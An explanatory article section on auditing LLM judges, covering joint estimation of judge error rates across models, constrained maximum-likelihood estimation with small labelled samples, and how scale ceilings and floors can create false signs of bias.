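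Google warns in its guidance on auditing judges that judges may give higher scores to answers from related models, as reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). That could have affected how Gemma 4 judged Gemma 3, but it can't fully explain the gap, because Mistral Large showed a similar one.

### Estimating many models at once

Jain and colleagues also made what they called a strong assumption, that each judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades. Their 14 models had all graded one another's programming feedback, which gave 196 pass rates. From these they estimated 42 unknowns: the share of good feedback from each model, and each judge's TPR and TNR. Their program searched for the values that best reproduced the observed pass rates when put into the pass-rate equation.

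Although there are more observations than unknowns, the pass rates alone can't determine how much of the feedback is bad. Suppose every model produced half as much bad feedback, 3.75% instead of 7.5%. The judge with a TPR of 96% would still pass 94.4% of the feedback if its TNR were 46% instead of 25%. The other judges' TNRs could change in a similar way, leaving all 196 pass rates the same.

Human labels rule out most of these alternatives. Jain and colleagues penalised estimates that differed from the values measured on labelled feedback, most heavily for errors in the true negative rate (TNR). Without any labelled sets, the method's largest error in estimating the share of a model's feedback that was good was 15.8 percentage points. With one labelled set, the method matched the best voting rule, the minority veto. Five sets cut the error to 1.2 points, about half the veto's.

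The small error is less impressive than it sounds. Calibrating on five of the six labelled sets leaves only one model for testing, so the "maximum" is the error for a single model, averaged over the six possible choices. The labelled models were also similar in quality. Five produced between 92.8% and 95.4% good feedback, and GPT-4 produced 86.5%. Guessing that each model matches the average of the other five would give an average error of about 2.3 percentage points.

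The method is also likely to overrate a new model whose mistakes are harder to spot. If 92.5% of the model's feedback is good but the judge's TNR on it is 15% instead of the assumed 25%, the judge will pass 95.2% of the feedback and the corrected estimate will be 96%. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder for judges to catch, so this could easily happen when a developer tests a better model.

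### Limiting the possible error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labelled sample from the model being evaluated instead of borrowing error rates. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood estimation, combines this sample with a much larger set that only the judge has graded. It finds the failure rate and judge error rates that make all the observed results most probable, considering only error rates within a plausible range.

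The labelled sample sets this range. If people find 30 bad items and the judge fails 8 of them, the method allows a TNR between about 19% and 37%. With 80 failures out of 300, the range narrows to about 24% to 30%. (The paper counts a failure as the "positive" result, so its true positive rate is what we have called TNR.)

These are 75% ranges, so each has about a one-in-four chance of missing the true value. Shen and colleagues accept this risk because the limits stop a small sample from producing extreme estimates. The basic method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that estimates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

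A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error only about 16% smaller. If the error comes mainly from having too few labels, labelling about 43% more items would reduce it by the same amount. The method helps most when labels are scarce, but it still requires some.

### False signs of bias at the ends of a scale

When a grader gives scores instead of verdicts, the limits of the scale can make a fair grader look biased. Suppose a grader tries to add two points to every score on a 10-point scale. Human markers give essays from one school a 6, and the grader gives them an 8. Human markers give essays from another school a 9, but the grader gives them a 10 because it can't give an 11. The first school gets two extra points and the second gets only one, which an auditor could mistake for favouritism towards the first school.

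A judge that avoids one end of the scale can cause a similar problem. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as close companions. It compares test conversations with control conversations, using an analysis fixed in advance. A second judge rarely gave a 0, so it scored many responses as neutral when the original judge had treated them as keeping a healthy distance. The average control score was 0.29 with the original judge and 1.21 with the second, which left less room for the test conversations to score higher.

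With the original judge, 1 of 24 comparisons showed a negative effect, but with the second judge, 8 did, including all three measures for both Claude models. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98), so the ranking was much more trustworthy than the size or direction of the individual effects. A missing 0 would normally shrink differences, not reverse them. *CoMPASS* suggests that the second judge applied one clause of the rubric much more widely than intended.

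Auditors can check whether an effect persists away from the ends of the scale. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this for their finding that judges lower their scores when the prompt mentions an earlier failure. A text that scores close to 5 out of 5 has more room to fall than to rise, which could create a false effect. But scores that weren't at the top also fell, by an average of 0.23 points, so the limit of the scale couldn't explain the whole result.

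Comparing results from different scoring schemes can also mislead. Sunkavalli tested for a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. The planned comparison used different schemes and suggested that AI judges showed at least as much of this effect as trained human raters. On the same scheme, no judge showed a stronger effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

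Differences in the work being graded can also look like bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the wording of the instructions seemed to change how race affected scores, but the effect disappeared when the analysis used the same applications for each wording.

A Tobit model is a statistical method that can help when many scores are at the end of a scale. It treats a 5 out of 5 as "5 or more" and estimates what the scores would have been without the limit. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used it in a survey of people's attitudes to policy risks and found no evidence that the top of the scale had hidden an effect. The estimates depend on an assumption about how the unseen scores are distributed, so the method can't fully replace a scale with more room at the top.

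For a grader with a pass mark, auditors can compare the share of work at or below each score instead of averages. *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach, combining a judge's scores for every response with human ratings for a small subset. In one example, a change to a system leaves the median rating the same but reduces the share of responses rated 1 by 10 percentage points. A judge that never gives a 1 would miss this improvement, so the human ratings have to include some of the worst work.
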